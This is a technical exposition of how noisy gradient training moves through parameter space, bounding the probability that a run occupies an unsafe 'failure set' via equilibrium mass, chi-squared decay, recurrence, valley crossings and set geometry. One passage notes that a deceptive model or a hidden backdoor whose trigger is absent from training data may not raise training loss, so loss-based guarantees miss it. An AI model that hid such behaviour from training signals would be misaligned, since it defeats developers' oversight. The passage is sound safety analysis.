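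The mirror-image argument about loss curves applies here too. Runs starting at −10 and 10 are always equally far from equilibrium by any measure that treats left and right alike. But at t = log 2, the occupancy probability is about 10⁻²⁵ for the run from −10, compared with 75% for the run from 10.

Faster convergence doesn't help either. Multiplying both the curvature and σ² by 10 leaves the equilibrium distribution unchanged but makes everything happen ten times as fast. The occupancy probability still climbs to 75%, but it gets there sooner and stays high for a shorter time.

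The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set. *A summary of One-Dimensional Diffusions* (Lototsky, 2023) gives conditions, met here, under which this distance goes to zero. But the distance is far too coarse a measure for a rare set. At t = 5 it is 0.027, which on its own would allow an occupancy probability of 2.7%, or 850 times the equilibrium mass. The true value is 1.3 times the equilibrium mass. The distance alone guarantees an occupancy probability of at most twice the equilibrium mass only from about t = 11.7, but the run reaches that level at about t = 4.1.

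### Certain to enter, briefly inside

Every run in this example enters the failure set. Each run starts at 10 and eventually falls below 4, and because its path is continuous, it must pass through every value in between. The entry probability is therefore 1, although the occupancy probability never exceeds 75.3%.

Most runs enter early. A run that has not yet entered must still be above 6, so the chance that a run has not entered by time t is at most P(Qₜ > 6). This bound is 12% at t = log 2, 0.6% at t = 1 and less than 6 in 100,000 at t = 1.5. The exact distribution of the entry time is much harder to find than the distribution of Qₜ. *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, a mathematical note, warns against expecting first-passage times to be as straightforward.

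The noise-free path 10e^(−t) reaches 6 at t = 0.51 and 4 at t = 0.92, so it spends log(6/4), about 0.41 units of time, inside. For the noisy run, the textbook chapter *One-dimensional homogeneous diffusions* has a general formula for the expected time in a set before the run reaches a given level. Applied to the time spent in [4, 6] before the run first reaches the minimum, it becomes

∫₄⁶ e^(−y²/2) (∫₀ʸ e^(z²/2) dz) dy

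or about 0.43. So noise adds about 5% to the time spent inside, and the path without noise is a good guide to it.

The run is certain to enter the failure set only if its path is continuous. Real training moves in steps, and a large step can clear the set, as the long steps of exact descent cleared the valley. With a step size of 0.5, the first step takes the run from 10 to 5 plus a standard normal error. About 68% of runs land in the failure set, and 16% land below 4 without entering it. With a step size of 0.01, a step from inside or near the set would need an error of about 14 standard deviations to clear it.

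### Coming back

After the first crossing, the run settles around the minimum, but it keeps moving. The same textbook chapter proves that a one-dimensional diffusion returns to every level again and again, forever, if a certain function S is unbounded in both directions. The function comes from the drift and the noise. Here its slope is

S′(x) = e^(x²/2)

which grows without limit on both sides, so the condition holds. Mathematicians call such a process recurrent. Lototsky notes that when the noise has constant strength, as in Langevin dynamics, it is enough for the equilibrium distribution to exist, so the conclusion is not special to a quadratic loss.

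If the noise stays on and time is unlimited, a run enters every interval with probability 1, however high the loss there and wherever the run starts. Even the run that starts at −10 eventually enters [4, 6]. A developer who wants a useful bound therefore has to fix a time horizon or bound the expected time inside the interval instead of the probability of entry.

The horizon makes an enormous difference. The chapter also gives expected hitting times, and for a run at the minimum the expected wait before it next reaches 4 is

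√(2π) ∫₀⁴ e^(z²/2) Φ(z) dz

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This comes to about 2,000 units of time, compared with less than one unit for the first arrival from 10. Returns are close to random in their timing, so a settled run has roughly a 0.5% chance of entering the set in the next 10 units and an even chance of entering it in the next 1,400. All the while, its occupancy probability stays at about 3.2 in 100,000.

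According to Lototsky, the long-run share of time that a run spends in a set equals the set's equilibrium mass. A settled run would therefore need about 13,000 units of time, or 1.3 million steps at a step size of 0.01, to spend as long in the failure set as it did on the first crossing. In any shorter training run, most of the expected time in the failure set comes from the first crossing, which the equilibrium mass does not measure.

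Recurrence also shows how much the occupancy probability leaves out. Berglund stresses that Brownian motion, as a distribution over whole paths, holds far more information than the separate distributions at each time. The same is true here. Suppose that instead of fresh noise at every moment, each run drew one standard normal number Z at the start and then followed

Qₜ = 10e^(−t) + √(1 − e^(−2t)) Z

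At each individual time, this parameter has the same distribution as the Langevin run, so the two have the same occupancy probability for every set. But each run of this parameter moves smoothly to its own value Z and stays there. The probability that it is ever in [4, 6] after t = 5 is about 4 in 100,000, while for the Langevin run it is 1. Occupancy probabilities alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

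### A failure set beside the path

On a line, a run has no way around the failure set. To see what changes when it does, add a second parameter with the same curvature and independent noise of the same strength:

J(x, y) = ½(x² + y²)

The run starts at (10, 0), and the failure set is the square where x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 3 and 5. The noise-free path follows the x-axis and stays at least 3 units from the square.

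At t = log 2, the x-coordinate is in range with probability 0.75, as before. The y-coordinate is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.87, so 3 is about 3.5 standard deviations away, and y is in range with probability 2.7 in 10,000. The two coordinates are independent, so the occupancy probability is the product, 2 in 10,000. It peaks slightly later, near t = 0.86, at 2.7 in 10,000, because y is still spreading out while x is leaving its range.

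A run is no longer certain to enter the square within a short time, since most runs pass below it, but it is still certain to enter eventually. The lecture slides *SDEs introduction* (2020) show that an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process in any number of dimensions reaches a large enough ball around the minimum in finite expected time. The process keeps returning to that ball, and each time its probability of going on to the square is at least some fixed positive number.

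The square swells even though its occupancy probability stays small. The peak probability is more than 6,000 times the equilibrium mass, which is only about 4 in 100 million. Because a large swelling factor can accompany a small risk, a developer should look at the occupancy probability rather than the ratio.

Moving the start to (10, 8) removes the protection. The noise-free path is now a straight line to the origin, and it reaches (5, 4), the centre of the square, at t = log 2. Each coordinate is then in range with probability 0.75, so the occupancy probability is 57%. That is about 13 million times the equilibrium mass, compared with 24,000 times in one dimension, because the second parameter makes the failure set far rarer at equilibrium.

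## Noisy training in many dimensions

If adding a second parameter makes a failure set less probable at equilibrium, having a billion parameters might make it extremely improbable. Oberman proves results for any number of parameters d and any loss whose curvature lies between m and L everywhere. He bounds the failure set's equilibrium mass and how far the occupancy probability at time t can be from that mass.

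### How rare a failure set is at equilibrium

The equilibrium density is proportional to exp(−2J/σ²). Shift the loss so that its minimum is 0. By the energy gap, the loss is at least ψ(α) everywhere in the failure set, so the integral of exp(−2J/σ²) over the set is at most e^(−2ψ(α)/σ²) times the set's volume V. Dividing by the same integral over the whole space turns this into a probability. Since the curvature never exceeds L, the loss is at most (L/2)|Q − Q*|², and the integral over the whole space is at least that of a Gaussian bell, (πσ²/L)^(d/2). Therefore

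equilibrium mass ≤ V (L/πσ²)^(d/2) e^(−2ψ(α)/σ²)

This has the same form as Oberman's bound, K e^(−Ad/2), with A = log(πσ²/L) and everything else in K. If A is positive and K doesn't grow with d, the equilibrium mass is exponentially small in the number of parameters. For the loss ½|Q|² with σ² = 2, the equilibrium is a standard normal in every direction and A is log(2π), or about 1.84. A cube of side 1 has volume 1 in every dimension, so with 100 parameters its equilibrium mass is at most about 10⁻⁴⁰, wherever it lies.

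A is less meaningful than it looks, because σ²/L is a squared length and the sign of its logarithm depends on the unit used to measure the parameters. With a unit ten times as large, every coordinate shrinks tenfold, σ² falls from 2 to 0.02, and A drops from 1.84 to −2.77. The bound doesn't change, because the volume of the cube is now 10^(−d) and K changes to compensate.

If we write the failure set's volume as V = ℓ^d, where ℓ is the side of a cube with the same volume, the first two factors of the bound combine into (Lℓ²/πσ²)^(d/2), which doesn't depend on units. This shrinks exponentially with d if ℓ stays below √(πσ²/L), about 2.5 equilibrium standard deviations on the loss ½|Q|². The exponential decay therefore holds for failure sets that are small, on average, in every direction. For larger sets, the argument can fail even when the equilibrium distribution puts very little mass on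 them. At d = 100, a cube with sides of 3 standard deviations centred on the minimum holds only about 6 in 10 million of the equilibrium distribution, but the volume bound is far above 1.

Oberman's other equilibrium bound uses distance instead of volume. A loss of ψ(α) is possible only at a distance of at least r₀ = √(2ψ(α)/L) from the minimum. Strong convexity keeps the average distance at equilibrium to at most √(dσ²/2m), and makes larger distances at least as unlikely as they would be for a Gaussian. Whenever r₀ exceeds this average,

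equilibrium mass ≤ exp(−(m/σ²)(r₀ − √(dσ²/2m))²)

As the noise becomes small, the exponent approaches −2(m/L)ψ(α)/σ², so the height of the energy gap, discounted by the condition number, does the work.

However, the energy gap has to exceed dLσ²/4m, which grows with the number of parameters, because noise raises the loss of a settled run and each parameter adds to the increase. On ½|Q|² with σ² = 2, each parameter adds ½ on average, so a settled run with 100 parameters has a loss of around 50, and an energy gap of 8 does not block it.

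Oberman combines the two bounds into one formula whose rate is the larger of A and 4mψ(α)/(Ldσ²). The formula leaves out K and the correction for the average distance, and it should not be used when the gap is close to the threshold. For example, if d = 16 and the failure set is all settings between 4 and 10 units from the minimum, the loss there is at least 8. The uncorrected barrier rate alone would then limit the mass to e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000, but the true mass is 45%.

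### A half-space that extra parameters do not shrink

More dimensions don't necessarily make unsafe regions rarer. On the same loss, suppose the failure set contains every setting whose first coordinate is more than 4 standard deviations above the minimum. Its equilibrium mass is 3.2 in 100,000 whether there is one parameter or a billion, because the other coordinates don't affect which settings are in the set.

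The energy gap holds here, since the loss in the half-space is at least 8, but the assumption of a finite volume that K can absorb fails. Cutting the half-space off at a large distance doesn't help. To keep most of its mass, the cut must be at least about √d from the minimum, and the remaining volume then grows fast enough with d to overwhelm the decaying factor. The distance bound also weakens as d grows. It gives 1% at d = 1 and 61% at d = 9, and it is uninformative from d = 16 onward. A slab between two parallel planes, such as all settings with a first coordinate between 4 and 6, behaves the same way.

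Failure sets like these may well be the usual kind. Suppose a dangerous behaviour depends on only k of the d directions in parameter space. The failure set then extends without limit in the other d − k directions, and on this loss its equilibrium mass depends on k alone. If ten directions are enough to switch the behaviour on, a model with a billion parameters gets no extra protection from its size. A developer therefore can't rely on the exponential decay because of the parameter count, and would first need evidence that the unsafe behaviour requires particular values along a large share of all directions at once.

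### A bound for every moment of the run

The result for the run itself needs no assumption about volume or shape. Let p be the equilibrium mass of the failure set, μ the equilibrium density and νₜ the density of the run at time t. The chi-squared distance of the start from equilibrium is

chi² = ∫ (ν₀/μ − 1)² μ dQ

It is zero when the run starts in equilibrium, and large when the start puts much of its probability where equilibrium puts little. Oberman proves that on a loss with curvature at least m,

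P(Qₜ ∈ A) ≤ p + √(chi²·p) e^(−mt)

The proof follows the density ratio uₜ = νₜ/μ, which is 1 everywhere once the run has settled. Under Langevin dynamics it obeys

∂uₜ/∂t = (σ²/2)Δuₜ − ∇J·∇uₜ

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. Let chi²ₜ be the chi-squared distance at time t, which is the variance of uₜ under μ. Differentiating it and integrating by parts gives

d(chi²ₜ)/dt = −σ² ∫ |∇uₜ|² μ dQ

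So the distance falls for as long as the ratio has any slope. A Poincaré inequality supplies the speed. It limits how much a function can vary overall when its slope is small, and with curvature at least m it takes the form

variance of f under μ ≤ (σ²/2m) ∫ |∇f|² μ dQ

Applied to uₜ, this makes the right-hand side of the previous equation at most −2m·chi²ₜ, and so chi²ₜ ≤ chi²·e^(−2mt).

It remains to get from the whole distribution to one set. Let 1_A be the indicator of the failure set, equal to 1 inside and 0 outside. The occupancy probability exceeds p by the integral of (uₜ − 1)·1_A under μ. Because uₜ − 1 averages to zero, subtracting the constant p from the indicator changes nothing:

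P(Qₜ ∈ A) − p = ∫ (uₜ − 1)(1_A − p) μ dQ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of chi²ₜ times the square root of p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of the indicator. Dropping the factor 1 − p gives the bound. Centring the indicator matters for common sets but gains almost nothing for rare ones, since p(1 − p) and p differ by one part in a million when p is one in a million. Oberman nevertheless presents it as a dramatic improvement for rare sets.

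With p = 10⁻⁶, chi² = 10⁴ and m = 1, the bound starts at 0.1. It falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁴ at t = 5 and reaches 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the equilibrium mass, at t = 11.5. The bound is nearly tight at the start. If 10% of runs start inside the failure set and the rest follow the equilibrium distribution outside it, chi² is almost exactly 10⁴ and the occupancy probability is 0.1.

A run that starts from a single setting has an infinite chi² at time zero and a finite one at any later time. For the one-parameter run from 10 to the neighbourhood of 0, we can compute chi²ₜ exactly and apply the last step of the proof at each time. This guarantees that the occupancy probability is at most twice the equilibrium mass from about t = 7.5, earlier than the t = 11.7 obtained from the total variation distance. The run actually meets this limit from t = 4.1.

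### Why burn-in grows with the number of parameters

Oberman defines the burn-in as the time at which the second term of the bound has shrunk to p:

burn-in = (1/2m) log(chi²/p)

If p has the form K e^(−Ad/2), then log(1/p) contains the term Ad/2, and the burn-in grows in proportion to d. The burn-in also depends on chi², which usually grows with d too. When the coordinates are independent, 1 + chi² for the whole starting distribution is the product of the 1 + chi² values for each coordinate, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

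The burn-in grows as p shrinks mostly because it measures how long the occupancy probability takes to get close to p itself. Take a failure set with an equilibrium mass of p = 10⁻⁴⁰ and a start with chi² = 10⁴. The burn-in is 51 time units, more than four times as long as in the worked numbers above, yet the bound on the occupancy probability is about 10⁻¹⁸ at the start. A developer who needs that probability to stay below one in a million has no reason to wait for it to approach 10⁻⁴⁰.

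The growth through chi² affects the guarantee, and much of that effect comes from the method of proof. Suppose the equilibrium is a standard normal in d dimensions, and the run starts from a Gaussian around the minimum with half that variance in every direction. Then 1 + chi² = (4/3)^(d/2). For a failure set with p = 10⁻⁶, the table compares Oberman's burn-in with the time at which the exact chi²ₜ guarantees at most twice the equilibrium mass.

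| Parameters | Burn-in from the general bound | Time needed using the exact chi²ₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 72 million | 8.1 |

The general bound guarantees only that chi² shrinks by a fixed factor per unit of time, so it allows a very long time for a value as large as (4/3)^(500,000,000) to become small. In fact, each coordinate settles separately, and chi² collapses once all of them have nearly settled, which takes time proportional to log d. For a model of realistic size, the general bound is therefore far too weak to use as it stands, even on the easiest loss. Sharper results that track log(1 + chi²) instead of chi² avoid most of the problem, and Oberman relies on such results for discrete steps.

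The starting distribution can also be too spread out. If it is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, Oberman's estimate of chi² is finite only when the starting variance is below σ²/L. On the loss ½|Q|², chi² itself is finite exactly when the starting variance is below this limit, which is twice the equilibrium variance.

### Discrete steps and real noise

The argument that uses chi-squared distance to bound the probability of being in the failure set involves only two fixed distributions, so it also applies to gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. If the chi-squared distance after k steps is at most ε(k)², the occupancy probability is at most p + ε(k)√p. However, ε(k) no longer goes to zero, because the discrete run settles into a slightly different distribution from the continuous one.

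In the one-parameter example, the discrete run settles to a variance of 1/(1 − h/2) instead of 1. The probability of a rare set is sensitive to small changes in the spread, so the long-run probability of being above 4 is 1.5 times the equilibrium mass at a step size of 0.1, and 74 times at a step size of 1, which is 1/L. In many dimensions, the guarantee worsens faster than the run does. With 1,000 parameters and a step size of 0.1, the guarantee for the half-space from earlier never falls below about 1%, while the discrete run's probability of being there settles at 5 in 100,000.

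The assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction matters just as much. If the noise along the first coordinate has twice the assumed standard deviation, the edge of the same half-space is 2 standard deviations from the minimum instead of 4, and the long-run occupancy rises from 0.0032% to 2.3%. A single average noise level for the whole model would not show this.

In real training, the strength and direction of minibatch noise also depend on the current parameters, and *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) models noise of this kind. In the paper's setup, the noise vanishes at a minimiser, because a model that fits every training example perfectly has a zero gradient on every minibatch. A run that reaches such a point stops moving, so it does not keep returning to rare sets as it would under Langevin dynamics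 with constant noise.

Their main result concerns networks in the lazy regime, where a large multiplier on the output lets training succeed while the parameters barely move. They prove that if the multiplier is large enough, then with high probability the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting values forever. This directly limits the probability of entering any failure set beyond that distance, which Oberman's theorem cannot do. However, the result applies only to training that hardly changes the parameters.

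Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than under a Gaussian, has the opposite effect. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) cites work that finds heavy tails in the gradient noise of neural networks. With such noise, a single extreme error can throw the run out of a valley that it would have to climb out of in many small steps under Gaussian noise. If the tails fall off with exponent α, the number of steps before such a jump grows roughly as (1/h)^α. With h = 0.01 and α = 1.5, that is on the order of 1,000 steps.

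Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the length of each step, restores some of the protection. A run may then need several large jumps to leave the valley, and the escape time for j jumps grows roughly as (1/h)^(j(α−1)+1). In the same example, a run takes around 100,000 steps to leave a valley three jumps wide.

Researchers have not settled whether real training has heavy tails in the relevant sense. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, point out that for a fixed set of training examples and a suitably well-behaved loss, the minibatch error has a maximum size. Bounded noise can't have a true power-law tail, so with small enough steps, escapes should again be slow, as they are under Gaussian noise. At the step sizes developers use, the largest errors may still be big enough that the heavy-tailed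 model describes training better.

### More than one valley

The proof of the bound along the run uses strong convexity only to obtain the Poincaré inequality. The same proof works for any loss whose equilibrium distribution satisfies such an inequality, with m replaced by the rate from that inequality.

One way to obtain a rate is to write the loss as J = J₀ + b, where J₀ is strongly convex and b is a bounded perturbation that may create bumps and extra valleys. A lemma of Richard Holley and Daniel Stroock, which *Fast Convergence for Langevin Diffusion with Manifold Structure* (2020) sets out in its general form, limits the damage. Here it gives

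guaranteed rate ≥ m e^(−2R/σ²)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of b. If R is 5σ², the guaranteed rate can be smaller by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The burn-in of 11.5 time units in the worked numbers becomes about 250,000, or 25 million steps at a step size of 0.01. The volume bound on the equilibrium mass suffers too, since Oberman notes that its prefactor can grow by the same exponential factor.

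This is a worst case, because the lemma takes account only of the range of b. An isolated bump that every run can walk around costs as much in the formula as a ridge that separates two valleys. Menz and Schlichting (2012), in *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape*, avoid this by treating each valley separately. They show that a run settles quickly within a valley and that nearly all the delay comes from the rare crossings between valleys. They also prove the Eyring–Kramers formula, which puts a number on that delay. With a single parameter it gives an average wait of roughly

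(2π/√(J″(bottom)·|J″(top)|)) e^(2H/σ²)

for a run that has to cross a ridge of height H above the valley floor.

The loss J(x) = (x² − 1)² has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and 1, separated by a ridge of height 1. When σ² = 0.2, the ridge is 5σ² high. A run settles inside its valley in a fraction of a time unit, then stays there for about 24,000 units on average before crossing the ridge, so the slowdown by a factor of e¹⁰ does occur here.

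If one of the two valleys is unsafe, its equilibrium mass is ½. But a run that starts in the safe valley has only about a 0.4% chance of crossing within 100 time units, so the equilibrium mass greatly overstates its risk. A run that starts in the unsafe valley will almost certainly still be there after 100 units. The starting valley therefore determines the outcome of any training run of ordinary length. This also holds if the unsafe valley is somewhat shallower, in which case its equilibrium mass can be small and greatly understate the risk for a run that starts there.

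For fine-tuning, Oberman suggests applying the strongly convex theory inside a single valley. A coupling argument makes this precise by replacing the loss outside the valley's convex part with something strongly convex. The real run and the run on the altered loss are identical until they first leave the convex part, so the real occupancy probability is at most the bound for the altered loss plus the probability that the run has left. However, the convex part ends well below the ridge. In the example, it ends at x = 0.58 on the inner side, where the loss is 0.44, compared with 1 at the ridge. The exponential factor in the waiting time is therefore about 85 instead of 22,000, and the probability of having left soon dominates a bound of one in a million.

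Azizian and colleagues show that waiting times are exponential for stochastic gradient descent itself, without approximating its discrete steps by Langevin dynamics. If the gradient errors are Gaussian with variance s² in each direction, the number of iterations needed to reach the global minimum grows like exp(2H/(hs²)), where h is the learning rate and H is the largest climb in loss the run may have to make. Halving the learning rate doubles the exponent, which can raise this factor from 22,000 to 485 million. A run therefore tends to stay in its current valley as its learning rate falls.

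They tested this on a loss with two parameters and three valleys, with 500 runs at each of several step sizes. All runs started near the middle valley, and the global minimum lay on one side of it. Some runs went directly to the minimum, but others first fell into the valley on the far side, which was deeper than the middle one, and had to climb out again. These detours accounted for most of the average time, and the predicted growth rate fitted the measurements with an R² of 0.97. For safety the detours matter more than the average, because some runs enter a failure set in the far valley and stay there for a long time, even though it lies off every direct route from the start to the minimum.

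Azizian and colleagues also prove that the exponentially long waits disappear if every local minimum is a global one, and cite conditions under which this holds for neural networks. But some global minima may be safe and others unsafe, so a run can reach the lowest loss without such a wait and still end at an unsafe minimum.

### Failure sets that do not raise the loss

The energy gap links safety to the loss, but the link weakens as the curvature falls. Take the half-space of settings more than 4 units from the minimum along one coordinate, with σ² = 2. If the curvature along that coordinate is 1, the loss in the half-space is at least 8 above the minimum, and the equilibrium mass is 3.2 in 100,000. If the curvature is 0.01, the loss is at least 0.08 above the minimum, the standard deviation along the coordinate is 10, and the equilibrium mass is 34%. The guaranteed rate m also falls to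 0.01, so the run takes a hundred times as long to settle.

A deceptive model, or a hidden backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the training data, may not raise the training loss at all. If so, ψ(α) is zero and the distance bound is uninformative. The volume bound still holds without its last factor, so it can still show that a low-loss failure set is rare if the set is small in nearly every direction. But there is no reason to expect the set to be that small when many different parameter settings can produce the behaviour.

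Oberman's bound along the run still holds for such sets, because its proof does not use the energy gap. But the bound limits how far the occupancy probability can be from p in either direction, so if the failure set surrounds the minimum and p is high, faster convergence only brings the run to the unsafe model sooner. For example, with p = 0.9, chi² = 10⁴ and m = 1, the sharper form of the bound, which has p(1 − p) under the root, puts the occupancy probability between 0.8997 and 0.9003 from t = 11.5 onwards.

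## How the shape of the failure set changes the risk

The general bound for noisy training depends on a failure set only through its equilibrium mass p, so it gives the same guarantee for a small ball, a half-space and a thin slice with the same p. To find when the set's shape and position allow a better guarantee, Oberman works out three cases on a loss with the same curvature m in every direction. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below use m = 1 and σ² = 2, which make the equilibrium a standard normal in each of d directions.

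### Where a settled run spends its time

A settled run with many parameters is almost never near the minimum, even though the equilibrium density is highest there. With d parameters, the volume at distance r from the minimum grows as r^(d−1), while the density falls as e^(−r²/2). Their product peaks at r = √(d − 1), and nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell around that distance. The shell's thickness hardly depends on d. With 100 parameters, 99% of the equilibrium distribution lies at distances between 8.2 and 11.8 from the minimum. With a million parameters, it lies between about 998 and 1,002.

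The run keeps moving over this shell. If it is at Q now, then after a time t it is at

ρQ + √(1 − ρ²) Z, with ρ = e^(−t)

where Z is a fresh standard normal vector. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, suggests picturing the two positions as vectors of length √d with an angle of arccos ρ between them. After log 2 units of time, the run has therefore turned by about 60 degrees.

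Oberman considers three failure sets. The central ball lies well inside the shell and contains every setting within a given distance of the minimum. The far ball lies well outside the shell. The slice is the part of the shell within a given angle of a fixed direction.

### The local relaxation rate

In the one-parameter example, the mean of the run shrank as e^(−t) and the variance approached its final value as e^(−2t). These are the two slowest modes of the dynamics, where a mode is a pattern of deviation from equilibrium that decays without changing shape. On a quadratic loss with equal curvatures, the modes are polynomials in the coordinates, and a mode of degree k decays at rate km. *Regularity lemma for Gaussian polynomials* (2026) uses the same fact, stated for noise with correlation ρ, which multiplies the degree-k part of any function by ρ^k.

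A failure set responds only to the modes that its own indicator contains. Subtract p from the indicator so that it averages to zero, and split the result into parts φ₁, φ₂ and so on by degree. With u₀ as the ratio of starting density to equilibrium density μ, the occupancy probability is then exactly

P(Qₜ ∈ A) = p + Σₖ e^(−kmt) ∫ (u₀ − 1) φₖ μ dQ

If φ₁ is zero, the slowest deviation has no effect on the set at all. Oberman defines the local relaxation rate λ_A as the rate of the slowest mode that the indicator contains. It is at least m for every set, and it can replace m in the bound:

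P(Qₜ ∈ A) ≤ p + √(chi²·p) e^(−λ_A t)

A more obvious definition would use the ratio of the two quantities in the Poincaré inequality:

(σ²/2) ∫ |∇f|² μ dQ / variance of f

This energy ratio is at least m for every smooth f, but its value for the indicator does not give a useful local rate, because the indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the set. If we replace the jump with a ramp of width w, the squared slope is 1/w² over a strip of width w, which contributes about 1/w to the integral. As w goes to zero, the ratio goes to infinity for any set with a sharp edge, whether or not the run settles quickly there.

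### A ball around the minimum

The central ball has a local rate of exactly 2m because it is symmetric under Q → −Q. The degree-one modes are the coordinates, and each coordinate averages to zero over a set with this symmetry, so φ₁ vanishes. The degree-two mode |Q|² − d has a nonzero average over a ball of radius less than √d, because it is negative throughout the ball.

The doubled rate halves the burn-in, from 11.5 time units to 5.8 when p = 10⁻⁶ and chi² = 10⁴. The central ball contains the settings with the lowest loss, but with 100 parameters and a radius of 5, its equilibrium probability is only about 10⁻¹⁵. Noise also keeps most runs from entering the ball as they approach the minimum. A run that starts 20 from the minimum has an average squared distance of 100 + 300e^(−2t), which never falls below 100, while the ball's squared radius is 25.

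However, the central ball can't be a failure set under Oberman's assumptions, because it contains the minimiser, which he requires to be safe, and it violates the energy gap. His symmetry argument covers some sets that satisfy the assumptions, such as a pair of balls on opposite sides of the minimum, but there is no obvious reason for a neural network's unsafe settings to come in such pairs.

The rate measures only how quickly the occupancy probability settles, so doubling it doesn't make a failure set safer. For example, the half-space of settings whose first coordinate is above 4 has a rate of m. Adding its mirror image, where the coordinate is below −4, raises the rate to 2m. But it also enlarges the failure set, so the occupancy probability at every moment is at least as high as before.

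### A ball far from the minimum

A ball to one side of the minimum has no such symmetry. If it lies in the direction of the first coordinate, that coordinate is positive throughout the ball, so φ₁ isn't zero and the strict rate is m. But φ₁ can be extremely small. Let θ² be its share of the indicator's variance. Splitting the slow part from the rest gives Oberman's two-rate bound:

|P(Qₜ ∈ A) − p| ≤ √(chi²·p) (θe^(−mt) + e^(−2mt))

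The second term is the larger one until t = (1/m) log(1/θ), so the doubled rate governs until then. For a ball of radius r centred at Q₀, in units of the equilibrium standard deviation,

θ ≤ (|Q₀| + r) √(p/(1 − p)) and p ≤ e^(−(|Q₀| − r)²/2)

A ball of radius 5 centred at distance 20 from the minimum has p below 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ and θ below 10⁻²³, so the doubled rate holds for at least 53 time units, longer than the burn-in for any moderate chi².

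A far ball can still have a high occupancy probability if it lies between the start and the minimum. In the one-parameter example, the occupancy probability of the interval [4, 6] reached 75%. Oberman treats this interval as the one-dimensional counterpart of a slice, but it also fits his definition of a far ball.

In many dimensions, the risk also depends on the size of the ball. Suppose a run with 100 parameters starts at a distance of 40 from the minimum, and the far ball is centred halfway along the straight line from the start to the minimum. The noise-free path goes through the centre. But by the time the average position reaches the centre, noise has moved a typical run 8.7 away from it, so the probability that the run is inside a ball of radius 5 is only about 4 in 100 billion. If the radius is 12, the run is almost certainly inside, although the ball's equilibrium mass is at most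 about 10⁻¹⁴.

### A slice of the shell

The slice consists of settings between two distances from the minimum and within an angle α of some direction, where α is below 90 degrees. The coordinate along that direction is positive everywhere in the slice, so φ₁ is again not zero and the strict rate is m. Oberman concludes that the shape of the slice does not improve the general bound. He adds that no barrier separates the slice from the rest of the shell, so probability can flow into it freely.

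The strict rate is m for both the slice and the far ball, so the difference between them must come from the size of the slow part. But the two-rate bound holds for any bounded set, as Oberman notes, and θ is small whenever p is. A slice with p = 10⁻⁶ that lies within a distance of 12 from the minimum has θ of at most 0.012, so the doubled rate also applies to it for a while.

Boundedness isn't even necessary. *Reduction From Non-Unique Games To Boolean Unique Games* (2020), a paper on computational complexity, uses a known result called the level-k inequality, which limits the share of low-degree modes in any small set. For the slow part of a rare set it gives

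θ² ≤ 2e·p·log(1/p), approximately

At p = 10⁻⁶, the slow part is at most 0.0075% of the variance for a failure set of any shape. With this value and chi² = 10⁴, the two-rate bound gives a burn-in of 6.9 instead of 11.5. Most of the advantage that Oberman finds for the far ball therefore comes from its rarity.

Oberman's strict rate, λ_A, is a poor guide to the occupancy probability for the same reason. Moving a central ball sideways by a billionth of its radius lowers λ_A from 2m to m but barely changes the occupancy probability. Oberman calls the strict rate "brittle" and regards the two-rate bound as its robust form.

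He also proposes a geometric diagnostic, the conductance:

h = (σ²/2) × (equilibrium density added up over the boundary of A) / min(p, 1 − p)

The conductance h compares the flow across a set's boundary with the set's mass. Oberman calls a set flux-isolated if h stays above a positive constant as the number of dimensions d grows. On this loss, h cannot distinguish the three shapes. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space has the smallest boundary of all sets with the same equilibrium mass, so h is at least √(2/π), or about 0.8, for every set in any number of dimensions. The slice therefore meets the definition of flux-isolated, although Oberman lists it as the case that is not flux-isolated. He proves no general inequality between the conductance and the local rate.

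### The slowest shape is a half-space

Half-spaces are also the sets that a settled run leaves most slowly. Christer Borell proved in 1985 that, among sets with the same equilibrium mass, a half-space has the highest probability of containing a settled run both now and at a given later time. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that only half-spaces reach this maximum and that any set which comes close to it must nearly be a half-space. A failure set looks like a half-space when one direction in parameter space controls the unsafe behaviour.

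A run stays only briefly even in the shape it leaves most slowly. O'Donnell shows that if a settled run is inside a set of mass p, the chance that it is inside again after time t is at most p^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)), where ρ = e^(−t). For p = 10⁻⁶ and t = log 2, this limit is 1%, and the actual value for a half-space is a little under 0.5%.

The version for two different sets puts a limit on swelling without using the shape of either. Suppose the run starts from the equilibrium distribution restricted to a region of mass e^(−a²/2), and the failure set has mass e^(−b²/2), with b no larger than a. Once ρa has fallen below b,

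P(Qₜ ∈ A) ≤ exp(−(b − ρa)²/(2(1 − ρ²)))

With a = 10 and b = 4, this bound is uninformative before t = 0.92, when a run from the far region could still be crossing the failure set. The bound is 2.8% at t = 2 and falls to twice the equilibrium mass by about t = 4. The general chi-squared bound takes 29 time units to guarantee the same level. So on a quadratic loss, a better method of proof shortens the burn-in needed for this guarantee, whatever the shape of the failure set.

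### A ceiling from the starting density

None of these rates limits the occupancy probability during the early crossing. Oberman does so with a ceiling that holds at every time. Let M be the largest value of the ratio between the starting density and the equilibrium density. Then for every failure set and every t,

P(Qₜ ∈ A) ≤ M·p

The bound holds because, under Langevin dynamics, the density ratio uₜ at any setting is an average of the starting ratio u₀ over other settings. An average can't exceed the largest value, so uₜ never rises above M, and adding it up over the failure set gives at most M times p.

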